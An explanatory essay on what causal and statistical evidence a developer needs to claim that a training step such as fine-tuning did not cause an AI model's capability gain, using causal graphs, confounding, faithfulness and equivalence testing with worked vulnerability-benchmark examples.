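# What evidence is needed to show that an intervention did not cause a model's capability gain

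## What it means to say an intervention did not cause a gain

AI developers change their models often, and sometimes a changed model can do something risky that its predecessor could not, such as breaking into a protected computer system. The developer then has to work out what caused the new ability, and may conclude that a particular step in building the model did not cause it. This conclusion matters because the developer will go on using a step it has cleared. It is also hard to support, because the developer may miss an effect simply by not looking closely enough.

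Anthropic made two claims of this kind when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) attributed the model's above-trend gains to factors other than AI help with research. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) said that the company had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit software flaws, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) questions this second claim and suggests that Anthropic used explicit reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Both sides accept that the model got much better at hacking, so the rise in its scores can't show which explanation is right.

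### How developers build, change and test a model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, a developer trains the model on an enormous and varied collection of material for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and later checkpoints have had more training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as radiological images, or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A developer can also change the training data, for instance by removing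 documents with dangerous knowledge before pre-training begins.

A scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code around a model that let it work on a task in steps. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple one for finding security flaws. The model first rates every file in a software project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then each take one file, starting with the most likely, with a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". Each copy reads the code, runs it and writes a report. A final copy judges whether the reported bug is real and worth attention. This scaffold can raise the number of bugs found without changing the model's weights.

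An intervention is any deliberate change to how a developer builds or runs a model. To learn whether an intervention made a model more capable, developers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. A capability gain is a rise in what the model can do, and a higher score is only evidence of one. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that cannot answer a psychology question in the required format, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence. A score can also overstate a capability. If the test questions were in the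 training data, the model may simply reproduce remembered answers, which is one reason why Carlini and colleagues moved from known vulnerabilities to undiscovered ones.

Whether a better scaffold can cause a gain in a model's capability depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin count the weights and architecture as the model and treat everything around them as conditions of the test. On this definition, a better scaffold adds nothing to the model's own capability, though the model and scaffold together may be able to do much more than before. Danger usually depends on what the two can do together.

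### The effect of one change among three

In an invented example, a developer tests its models on finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The old release found 40% of the flaws in the test, and the new one found 52%. For the new release, the developer started from a later base checkpoint, fine-tuned the model on code reviews (the comments programmers write when they check one another's work) and put a new scaffold around it. The developer says the fine-tuning did not cause the gain.

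Write Y(1) for the score with the fine-tuning, and Y(0) for the score that the new release would have had without it, with the later checkpoint and the new scaffold still in place. The effect of the fine-tuning is the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

The developer knows that Y(1) is 52% but does not know Y(0). The old release's 40% can't be used as Y(0) because that release lacked all three changes. Subtracting 40 from 52 therefore gives the effect of all three changes together.

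Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this gap the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". One of his examples is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. The child cannot also spend that year on the standard programme, so nobody can observe what the child would have scored after it. Likewise, nobody can observe the same training run both with and without the code reviews.

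Developers have an advantage over teachers because they can copy a checkpoint exactly and fine-tune only one of the copies. Holland describes a similar case. Someone who flicks a light switch can be sure of having seen the room both ways only by assuming that the light has not been flickering by itself. Comparing the copied checkpoints assumes that nothing else relevant differs between them, including the test settings and any later training that the developer has to repeat. This assumption is often reasonable, but the copy without the fine-tuning is still a stand-in for Y(0), and how good a stand-in it is depends on how well the developer has kept everything else constant.

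"Without the fine-tuning" also needs to be defined. Holland argued that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. Hernán and Robins (2024) make the same point in the textbook *Causal Inference* with aspirin, whose effect is undefined until one specifies the dose, the duration and what the patient does instead. The alternative to fine-tuning on code reviews could be no further training, or the same amount of training on other text. The effect can also depend on the scaffold. Suppose that the code reviews teach the model to leave notes beside suspicious lines, and that only the new scaffold follows up on those notes. The fine-tuning then adds, say, 5 points with the new scaffold and nothing with the old one. A developer that ran its comparison with the old scaffold would correctly find no effect there, but would be wrong to conclude that the fine-tuning had no effect in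 the release, which uses the new scaffold.

An intervention can have no effect on average and still affect a particular model. Hernán and Robins imagine giving heart transplants to the twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero, yet the operation would kill six people and save six others. A fine-tuning recipe that raised the score in some runs and lowered it in others could average out to zero in the same way. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a coin flip where you are offered $10,000 for a correct guess, say heads, and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference in general, but on this flip it cost you $10,000. A developer that repeats its fine-tuning many times learns about the recipe, but why this one model can find these flaws is a question about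 a single run. Wang and colleagues warn that such questions typically need stronger assumptions, which often can't be tested.

### Confounders and mediators

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. In the graph for the invented release, the decision to make a new release is on the left and the test score is on the right. Arrows run from the decision to the later checkpoint, the fine-tuning and the new scaffold, because the developer made all three changes for the release. The checkpoint and the scaffold each have an arrow directly to the score. The fine-tuning has an arrow to "how thoroughly the model reads the code", which has an arrow to the score. The developer's denial amounts to saying that at least one arrow on this last route is missing, or that the route has very little effect on the score.

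The release decision is a confounder, a common cause of the intervention and the outcome that can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. It leads to the fine-tuning, and it also raises the score through the checkpoint and the scaffold. Releases with the fine-tuning would therefore outscore releases without it even if the code reviews did nothing. Wang and colleagues show the same pattern in a job-training programme, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Confounding can also hide a benefit. If the new scaffold had lowered the score by 5 points, it would have cancelled a 5-point benefit from the fine-tuning, and the developer would have seen no change.

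*Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language agents, lists this problem among its limitations. The second version of its training material changed six things at once. The untrained models also ran with their weights compressed to roughly 4 bits each and the fine-tuned one with roughly 8, so any difference between them might come from the compression. The study had only one training run for each condition, so it has no estimate of how much the results vary from run to run, and it leaves open which change caused the gain.

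How thoroughly the model reads the code is a mediator, a variable through which the intervention affects the outcome. Holding a mediator constant can make an effective intervention look ineffective. Suppose the developer compares the fine-tuned model with the other one only on tasks where both read the code equally thoroughly. The difference in score disappears because the comparison removes the more thorough reading that fine-tuning contributed. An analyst should hold confounders constant and, when estimating the total effect, let mediators vary.

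### Four claims in one sentence

"The fine-tuning was not the cause" can express at least four claims about the invented release:

- The no-effect claim: the score would have been the same without the fine-tuning.
- The small-effect claim: the fine-tuning raised the score by less than a stated amount.
- The minor-cause claim: the fine-tuning had some effect, but more than half of the gain would have come without it.
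- The already-there claim: the model could find these flaws before the fine-tuning, which only brought the ability out in the test.

Which of them is true depends on Y(0), the stated amount and what the model could do before. The new release scores 52% in each of the four possible cases below.

| Claim that holds | Score without the fine-tuning | Effect | Stated limit | Could the model already find the extra flaws? |
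|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 52% | 0 points | 2 points | Yes, but the fine-tuning brought nothing out |
| Small effect | 45% | 7 points | 8 points | No |
| Minor cause | 47% | 5 points | 2 points | No |
| Already there | 42% | 10 points | 2 points | Yes, with a better prompt |

The claims are separate, with one exception. If the no-effect claim is true, the small-effect claim is also true, because zero is below any limit, unless "small" means small but real. The small-effect claim can be true when the no-effect claim is false, as the 7-point case shows.

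The limit differs between the rows for the small-effect and minor-cause claims, which is the only reason one claim can hold there without the other. Under a limit of 8 points, an effect can count as small and still account for 7 points of a 12-point gain. Under a limit of 2 points, an effect can be too large to ignore even though most of the gain comes from elsewhere. Statisticians call this limit an equivalence margin and set it before the test. It should be based on how much extra skill at finding vulnerabilities would matter to safety, not on the share of the gain, because a tenth of a very large gain may be more dangerous than all of a small one.

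The already-there claim depends on the difference between score and capability. Suppose the test accepts an answer only if it names the file and the line, and the code reviews taught the model to answer in this form. Without the fine-tuning, the model scores 42%, but the same untuned model scores 52% when a prompt explains the form. The fine-tuning then had a large effect on the score and none on the capability. A developer who says "no effect", meaning on the capability, will sound dishonest to a reader who is thinking of the score. The claim is also uncomfortable for a developer to make, because if the ability was there before the fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint is dangerous too, and so is every copy of it already outside the company.

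### "Not shown to cause" and "shown not to cause"

Suppose the developer now makes the comparison properly. It runs the later checkpoint with the new scaffold on 100 vulnerability tasks, and the model scores 52% with the fine-tuning and 49% without it. A three-point difference on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance, so the developer reports that it found no significant effect. This is correct, because the test did not show that the fine-tuning caused any of the gain.

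It did not show the opposite either. Treating the results as independent draws gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about −11 to +17 points, which includes both zero and the entire 12-point gain. To show that the fine-tuning did not cause the gain, the developer needs a result that would have been unlikely if it had. Here, that means an interval narrow enough to exclude every effect large enough to matter. Even then, as Hernán and Robins point out, no one working from a sample can conclude with certainty that there is a causal effect, or that there is none.

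If an ability is harmless, such as writing limericks, little is lost by treating "not shown to have caused the gain" as "did not cause the gain". If the ability is dangerous, wrongly ruling out a cause is much worse than wrongly suspecting one. A developer that wrongly suspects its fine-tuning spends money on further tests and may delay a release. A developer that wrongly rules it out may train a stronger model on the same code reviews, or publish them for others to train on, without checking again for skill at finding vulnerabilities. It may also withdraw the new scaffold and believe that it has removed the problem.

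Developers have already acted on this asymmetry when judging what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several of them released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they did not wait for proof. The same standard fits a causal claim whenever a developer plans to rely on it to drop a precaution.

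## What a partly known causal graph can rule out

A developer that wants to show its fine-tuning did not cause a capability gain already knows part of the causal graph. Its training logs record what it did and in what order, and its past test results show which changes coincided with higher scores. Researchers in causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from data, have worked out when an incomplete graph is enough to show that one variable does not cause another. An incomplete graph is hardly ever enough to rule out a step that changed the model's weights.

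### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

Causal discovery starts from independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. D-separation is the rule for reading such independencies off a graph, and it can be explained with three small patterns.

In the chain fine-tuning → thoroughness → score, fine-tuned models score higher, but among models that read the code equally thoroughly, knowing which were fine-tuned no longer helps predict the score. Holding the middle variable constant blocks the path. A fork, such as fine-tuning ← release decision → scaffold, behaves the same way. Fine-tuning and the new scaffold tend to appear together because releases bring both, and this association disappears if the developer looks only at releases.

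A collider is a variable where two arrows meet, as in checkpoint → score ← scaffold. A collider blocks the path through it unless you hold it or one of its effects constant. If the developer chose the checkpoint and the scaffold by separate coin tosses, the two would be unrelated. But among models that scored 52%, one with an old checkpoint probably had the new scaffold, because something must have raised its score. A set of variables d-separates X from Y when holding the whole set constant blocks every path between them.

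In a chain, a reversed chain or a fork, the outer variables are related, but the relation vanishes once the middle variable is held constant. These three graphs are Markov equivalent, so independencies among the variables can't show which graph is right, however many models the developer tests. In a collider, the outer variables are unrelated until the middle one is held constant, and no other graph on three variables is equivalent to it. *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states the general result that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, meaning colliders whose two causes have no direct connection.

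A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, represents a class of equivalent graphs as a single graph. It has an arrow where every graph in the class has that arrow, and a plain line where the direction differs between graphs. The CPDAG for the chain is fine-tuning — thoroughness — score, with no arrows. The CPDAG for the collider keeps both arrows.

### Definite causes and definite non-causes

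X is a cause of Y in a graph if a directed path, a series of arrows all pointing the same way, runs from X to Y. When several graphs fit the data, Fang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- X is a definite cause of Y if it causes Y in every graph in the class.
- X is a definite non-cause of Y if it causes Y in none of them.
- X is a possible cause of Y if it causes Y in some of them and not in others.

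The class fine-tuning — thoroughness — score contains three graphs. Fine-tuning causes the score in one of them, so it is a possible cause. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (Zheng, Liu and He, 2024) applies the same definitions to any set of graphs. As the set shrinks, fewer variables remain merely possible causes, and none do when only one graph is left.

We can tell which case applies without listing the graphs. A partially directed path from X to Y is a path made of lines and arrows on which no arrow points back towards X. X is a definite non-cause of Y exactly when the CPDAG has no such path.

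The test for whether X is a definite cause of Y uses the critical set, which contains every neighbour of X that lies on a partially directed path from X to Y without shortcuts. A path has no shortcuts if only consecutive variables on it are directly connected. X is a definite cause exactly when it has an arrow to a variable in its critical set, or when at least two variables in the set are not directly connected to each other. The second condition works because two unconnected neighbours that both had arrows into X would form a v-structure, which the CPDAG would show. X must therefore have an arrow to at least one of them, and that arrow leads on to Y.

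Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a small medical network. Plain lines, whose direction the data do not determine, connect smoking to lung cancer and to bronchitis. Arrows lead from both diseases to shortness of breath. Lung cancer and bronchitis have no direct connection, so smoking must cause at least one of them, which makes it a definite cause of shortness of breath.

Excluding a cause is harder than confirming one. A single directed path from X to Y makes X a definite cause of Y, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. To exclude X, the developer has to rule out every path from X to Y. If even one of twenty remains possible, X is still a possible cause. *SNAP* (Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane, 2025) defines X as a possible ancestor of Y if X is an ancestor of Y, meaning a direct or indirect cause, in at least one of the equivalent graphs.

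An unresolved path can also prevent the developer from measuring the effect. *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs* (Perković, 2020) proves that if a possibly causal path from X to Y begins with a plain line, observational data can't determine the effect of X on Y. In the smallest example, X — Y, the same data fit both an arrow from Y to X, which would make the effect zero, and an arrow from X to Y, which would make it nonzero.

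### The three changes on one graph

The invented release involves six variables: the release decision, the checkpoint, the fine-tuning, the scaffold, how thoroughly the model reads the code, and the score. Two releases are too few to learn a graph from, so suppose the developer also has records of several hundred internal builds. In these builds, a planned release made changes to the checkpoint, the fine-tuning and the scaffold each more likely but did not guarantee any of them. Suppose also, for now, that no hidden variable influences more than one of the six.

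If the records show a link from fine-tuning to thoroughness and another from thoroughness to the score, the claim that fine-tuning did not cause the gain fails. The checkpoint, the scaffold and thoroughness are not directly connected to one another, so their arrows into the score form v-structures, and the CPDAG shows all three arrows. The other four connections, which join the release decision to each of the three changes and fine-tuning to thoroughness, appear as lines without arrowheads.

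The logs then orient these lines:

1. The developer decided on the release before it began the fine-tuning, so an arrow runs from the decision to the fine-tuning.
2. An arrow from thoroughness to the fine-tuning would now create a v-structure that the data did not show, so the arrow must run from the fine-tuning to thoroughness.
3. The decision also came before the developer picked the checkpoint and the scaffold, which orients the last two lines.

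Step 2 uses the first of Meek's four orientation rules. In *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge*, Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis (2017) reapply these rules after each new piece of knowledge. All seven connections now have arrows, and each of the three changes has a directed path to the score, so the developer can't rule out any of the changes. The developer could have reached this conclusion without the logs, because the critical set for fine-tuning contains thoroughness and the release decision, which are not directly connected.

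If the records instead show no link between fine-tuning and thoroughness, the fine-tuning has only one connection, a plain line to the release decision. It is still a possible cause because of the path fine-tuning — release decision — checkpoint → score. Perhaps the fine-tuning went so well that the developer decided to make a release, which brought in the later checkpoint and raised the score. But according to the logs, the decision came before the fine-tuning. The only arrow at the fine-tuning therefore points into it, which makes the fine-tuning a definite non-cause.

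The records may also be too incomplete to show whether the link exists. In that case, some of the graphs compatible with the records include the link and others don't.

| Change | Verdict from the build records | Verdict with the logs added |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | Definite cause | Definite cause |
| New scaffold | Definite cause | Definite cause |
| Fine-tuning, if it has a link to thoroughness | Definite cause | Definite cause |
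| Fine-tuning, if it has no such link | Possible cause | Definite non-cause |
| Fine-tuning, if the records leave the link open | Possible cause | Possible cause |

Fang and colleagues also found a way to check for a definite non-cause without drawing the whole graph. X is a definite non-cause of Y exactly when the two are independent once the developer holds constant every variable with a known arrow into X. Before the developer consults the logs, the fine-tuning has no known arrow into it, so the developer has to compare all fine-tuned builds with all the others. Thoroughness is higher among the fine-tuned builds because more of them were releases. With the logs, the developer knows to compare releases with releases and internal builds with internal builds, and the difference disappears if the fine-tuning has no link to thoroughness. Zheng and colleagues proved that the check still works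 after a developer adds this kind of background knowledge.

Time order is unusually good background knowledge, but only for ruling out causal relations. Bang and Didelez (2023) point out in *Do we become wiser with time?* that sorting variables into earlier and later tiers gives information about which causal relations are absent, but none about which are present. If A came before B, then B did not cause A, but A may not have caused B either. In their example with seven connections, independencies alone orient two, and adding three time tiers raises the total to six.

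Other kinds of background knowledge can make the search for open paths misleading. In a four-variable example from Perković and colleagues, an expert has said that D causes B. Causal graphs of this kind have no loops, so B can't cause D. But plain lines lead from B through C to D, and anyone who looked only at that path would conclude that B might cause D. This mistake is conservative, since it leaves open a cause that the developer could have excluded. Bang and Didelez proved that it can't happen when all the background knowledge comes from time tiers.

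Entering false background knowledge is a more serious mistake, because all these results assume that the knowledge is correct. A log may record the date of the formal decision to release the model but omit the conversation a month earlier, or it may give a date for a decision that the developer actually made after seeing the first fine-tuning results. The developer also can't enter "the fine-tuning does not affect the score" as background knowledge, because that is what it wants to show.

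The absence of a link between fine-tuning and thoroughness is weaker evidence than the dates. In *Ancestral Causal Inference*, Magliacane, Claassen and Mooij (2016) give findings of independence much less weight than findings of dependence, because a strong dependence is hard to mistake, while independence and a weak dependence look alike. Claassen and Heskes (2012) warn in *A Logical Characterization of Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that one wrong decision about independence can lead to a series of wrong arrows. The finished graph doesn't show that this has happened. Fang and colleagues tried their methods on five simulated gene networks, each with 100 genes and 310 observations, which is more than the number of comparable builds most developers have. The methods scored between 0.63 and 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of causal pairs scores 1.

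### Steps that changed the weights

The example assumes that the fine-tuning could directly affect the score only by making the model read more thoroughly, which no log can establish. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and everything the model does depends on the weights, so a realistic graph has an arrow from the fine-tuning to the weights and arrows from the weights to each of the model's behaviours. Every training step then has a path to every later score. If this is right, the graph's structure alone can rule out only steps that the tested model never went through.

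The same argument makes fine-tuning on radiological images a possible cause of skill at writing limericks, and the graph does not rule this out. A possible cause need not have a large effect, or even be likely to have one. A developer may have excellent reasons to think that the images did not improve the limericks, but those reasons come from what the images contain and how the model performs on tests, not from the graph.

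Holding the weights constant does not show that fine-tuning had no effect on the score. Once the weights are fixed, how they were produced gives no further information about the score, so fine-tuning and score are independent. But Magliacane and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent given Z, *and X does not cause Z*, then X does not cause Y. Fine-tuning changed the weights, which are a mediator, so the rule does not apply.

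More detail about the weights sometimes helps rule out fine-tuning as a cause. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which the developer can detach. If the developer detached them before the test, the fine-tuning can't have raised the score through them. This is still consistent with the argument, because the tested model then didn't include the fine-tuning.

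Even when the causal graph is only partly known, a log can show that the developer applied the code reviews to a side copy of the model, that the test ran without the new scaffold, or that a step took place after the test. Anthropic relied partly on time order when it denied that AI help with research caused its faster progress. But even a step on a side copy may affect the score indirectly. If the fine-tuned copy wrote or graded training examples for the main model, the code reviews may have influenced the main model through those examples. The developer therefore needs a record of where its training data came from as well as a record of which weights descend from which. If the tested model did go through a step, the developer needs another kind of evidence to rule out that step's effect, such as a rerun without it.

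### Hidden common causes

The example also assumed that no hidden variable influences two of the six. This is rarely true in real development. Engineers who prepare a fine-tuning run for a release may also repair faults in the test software without recording it. The repairs then raise the scores of fine-tuned models, and the fine-tuning appears to have caused the increase.

A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, allows for such variables. Each end of a connection has a mark. On the connection between X and Y, an arrowhead at X means that X does not cause Y. A plain end at X means that X causes Y, directly or indirectly, provided there is no selection bias in the sample. A circle at X means that the end is an arrowhead in some compatible graphs and plain in others. If both ends have arrowheads, neither variable causes the other, and a hidden common cause links them.

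A partial ancestral graph (PAG) can rule out a cause in much the same way as a CPDAG. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) shows that X does not cause Y if the PAG has no possibly directed path from X to Y. A possibly directed path is one on which no arrowhead points back towards X. The result also covers systems with feedback, which matters here because developers often test a model, retrain it on what it got wrong and test it again.

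Claassen and Heskes give a rule that can identify a non-cause without a complete graph. Suppose X and Y are independent, perhaps with some other variables held constant, and become dependent when Z is also held constant. Then Z does not cause X, Y, or any of the other variables held constant. Z behaves like a collider, and if it had caused Y, any variable that influenced Z would have influenced Y through it.

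A set of invented numbers shows the rule at work on a fine-tuning step that really has no effect:

- Half of the builds are for planned launches, which the records do not mention. These builds have better checkpoints and scaffolds and score 52%, while the rest score 40%.
- Code reviewers are free half of the time, regardless of launches.
- The developer fine-tunes on code reviews whenever a launch is planned or the reviewers are free.

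Fine-tuned builds then average 48% and the others 40%, so the fine-tuning seems to add 8 points. But builds average 46% whether the reviewers are free or busy. If the fine-tuning raised the score, builds would score higher when the reviewers are free, because more of them are fine-tuned then. Among the fine-tuned builds alone, the average is 52% when the reviewers are busy, because all of those builds are for launches, and 46% when they are free. Availability and score are therefore independent overall but dependent once the developer holds the fine-tuning constant, so by the rule the fine-tuning is not a cause of the score. The developer can reach this conclusion without knowing about the launches.

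Unlike an argument from structure, this argument could rule out a step as a cause even if the step changed the weights, because it relies on how the scores varied. It needs a variable like the reviewers' availability, which affects whether the step happens and has no other connection with the score. Many developers won't have one. Fang and colleagues note that rules of this sort are sound but not complete, so a developer that finds no such pattern has learned nothing about whether the step is a cause.

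Using logs as background knowledge is also harder with a PAG than with a CPDAG. Without hidden variables, Meek's four rules are enough to derive everything that background knowledge implies about the arrows. For the case with hidden common causes, Wang, Tao and Zhou (2024) added two rules in *New Rules for Causal Identification with Background Knowledge*, but wrote that a complete set for every kind of background knowledge had not yet been found. A developer that applies the known rules may therefore miss that its evidence rules out a step.

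### Effects that cancel out

Each time the developer concluded from "no association" that there was no causal path, it relied on faithfulness, the assumption that effects along different paths do not cancel out exactly. Suppose that the fine-tuning on code reviews teaches the model to find six more flaws in a test of 100. It also makes the model more cautious, so that it now refuses six tasks that it would otherwise have solved. The score was 52% without the fine-tuning, and it is 52% with it:

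52 + 6 − 6 = 52

The graph has two directed paths from fine-tuning to score, one through skill and one through refusals. Fine-tuning and score are not associated in the data, so a method that assumes faithfulness will classify fine-tuning as a definite non-cause. But the model will score 58% for anyone who finds a wording it does not refuse.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that effects along different causal paths would cancel exactly only by a remarkable coincidence. This is a fair defence in nature, where nobody adjusts one path to offset another, but a developer may do so deliberately. For example, it may see the score on a dangerous task rise during training and add examples of refusals until the score returns to its earlier level. Faithfulness is therefore least trustworthy for dangerous abilities, which are the ones developers most want to show an intervention did not cause.

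Recording refusals as a separate variable solves this problem. The fine-tuned model solved 52 of the 94 tasks it attempted, or 55%, and refused six tasks, while the earlier model refused none. The separate record reveals the path from fine-tuning through refusals to the score.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average, as with the heart transplants in Zeus's family. Fang and colleagues construct a case in which X has an arrow to Y and yet no effect on Y's average. A third variable influences both X and Y there, so the two are still associated and faithfulness holds. A simpler version for the running example has two kinds of task. On 40% of the tasks, which use an old programming language, the fine-tuning lowers the success rate from 50% to 20%. On the other 60%, it raises the rate from 10% to 30%. The overall rate is 26% either way:

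- without the fine-tuning: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%
- with the fine-tuning: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%

Faithfulness fails in this version. Both models take the same mix of tasks, and the fine-tuning's effects on the two kinds of task cancel out, so overall success is independent of the fine-tuning even though the graph has an arrow between them. The effects appear when the developer looks at each kind of task separately.

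Effects that nearly cancel are a more common problem than effects that cancel exactly. If fine-tuning raises the score by six points through added skill and lowers it by five through added refusals, the score rises by one point, which a test with 100 tasks can't distinguish from chance. The developer would find no association and would remove an arrow that belongs in the graph.

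## How a test result can show that an effect is absent or small

When the causal graph can't rule out the fine-tuning as a cause, the developer has to measure its effect. Suppose it runs the later checkpoint with the new scaffold, once with the fine-tuning and once without, on 200 fresh vulnerability questions for each model. The fine-tuned model scores 52%, and the comparison model scores 50%. The developer set its equivalence margin at 5 points and wants to say that the fine-tuning added less than that.

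### What a non-significant difference leaves open

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would move if the developer drew another set of questions of the same kind. When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between the two models is

√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) ≈ 0.05

or 5 points. By convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means almost 10 points. The developer found 2. But if the fine-tuning really added 5 points, a test of this size would give a significant result only about 17% of the time. It would miss the gain five times out of six, so missing it once is very weak evidence that there is no gain.

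*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and mistook this for evidence that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

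Repeating small trials doesn't help if researchers interpret each one separately. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, according to Altman and Bland, yet the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. A developer could miss a real effect in the same way by testing a series of fine-tuning runs on 200 questions and concluding separately that each run had no effect.

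### Testing against the margin

An equivalence test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the margin, whereas an ordinary significance test checks the assumption that there is no effect. The usual procedure, explained for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), uses two one-sided tests. One can reject every effect at or above the margin, and the other every effect at or below minus the margin. If both do so at the 5% level, we can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

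*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) gives an invented example comparing the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, with a margin of 10 beats per minute. An ordinary test gives p = 0.245, which doesn't show whether the heart rates differ. The two one-sided tests give p = 0.003 and p = 0.01, so the difference is below 10 beats per minute. In a second version of the example, they give p = 0.003 and p = 0.437. Because the second test fails, a difference of more than 10 beats per minute remains possible, and the researcher needs data from more deer.

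A safety claim needs only one of the two tests. If the fine-tuning made the model worse at finding flaws, it is still true that it didn't add 5 points. Medical researchers call a one-sided test against a margin a non-inferiority test when they want to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. The developer can exclude a gain as large as the margin if

observed difference + 1.645 × standard error < margin

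The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. Here it is 2 + 1.645 × 5, or about 10 points, so the developer can't exclude a 5-point gain. The developer should also investigate any large fall in the score, since more frequent refusals can hide a gain in capability.

The same upper bound of 10 points is too high to support the minor-cause claim, which is that more than half of the 12-point gain between releases would have come without the fine-tuning. That claim needs an upper bound below 6 points. A bound of 10 makes it unlikely that the fine-tuning produced the whole gain, but the 12-point figure is also an estimate with an error.

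### How many questions the developer needs

Power, in this setting, is the chance that the developer will be able to exclude the margin if the fine-tuning truly has no effect. The number of questions for 80% power follows in three steps:

1. If the true effect is zero, the observed difference will be below 0.84 standard errors in 80% of tests.
2. For the upper bound to stay below 5 points even then, 0.84 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49 standard errors must fit into 5 points. The standard error can therefore be at most about 2.01 points.
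3. With both scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of questions per model. Setting this equal to 0.0201 gives n ≈ 1,240.

This calculation adapts the sample-size formula for detecting a difference from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). It replaces the difference to detect with the margin, and 1.96 with 1.645 because the test is one-sided. Halving the margin quadruples the required number of questions, so a margin of 2.5 points would take almost 5,000 per model. The number also grows if the fine-tuning has a small real effect. A true gain of 2 points is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, so the developer would need about 3,400 questions to show that the gain is below 5 points.

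With its 200 questions, the developer could have shown that the fine-tuning caused at most a small gain only if the fine-tuned model had scored at least 3 points *lower* than the comparison model. If the fine-tuning had no effect, this would happen about one time in four.

An equivalence test also removes a developer's incentive to run a small study. If a developer treats "not significant" as "no effect", asking fewer questions makes it more likely to clear its fine-tuning. An equivalence test is harder to pass with fewer questions, and fine-tuning that truly adds 5 points or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many questions are used. For a very dangerous ability, the developer could lower this limit to 1%, which would raise the number of questions required from 1,240 to about 2,000.

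### Pairing, repeated answers and grouped questions

The figure of 1,240 assumes that each model answers its own random set of questions. If both models answer the same questions, the developer can compare them question by question, and whether the set happened to be easy no longer matters much. Miller shows that this pairing reduces the error whenever the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), half the variance with two separate sets. In the running example, the two models would then disagree on 50 of the 200 questions, with the fine-tuned model alone solving 27 and the other alone solving 23.

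Much of the remaining error arises because a model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on a 30-question mathematics contest varied by up to 15% when only the evaluation's random seed changed. Averaging several answers per question reduces this variation. Wang calculates that, on a 164-question programming test, the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over many answers.

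Averaging repeated runs can't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that each give the same answers every time and get 50 and 52 right out of 100 true-or-false questions. Repeating the test would always give 50 and 52, but another hundred questions could easily reverse the order. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, therefore separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about skill at finding vulnerabilities is about the wider population, because attackers aren't limited to the flaws in the test.

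Grouped questions increase the standard error. If the 200 questions come from 20 software projects, a model that understands one project will probably do well on all ten of its questions, so the developer gets less information than 200 unrelated questions would give. In Miller's analysis of real tests, taking the groups into account made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and three times as large on another, where 588 passages supplied more than 9,600 questions. To offset a threefold increase, a developer would need nine times as many questions.

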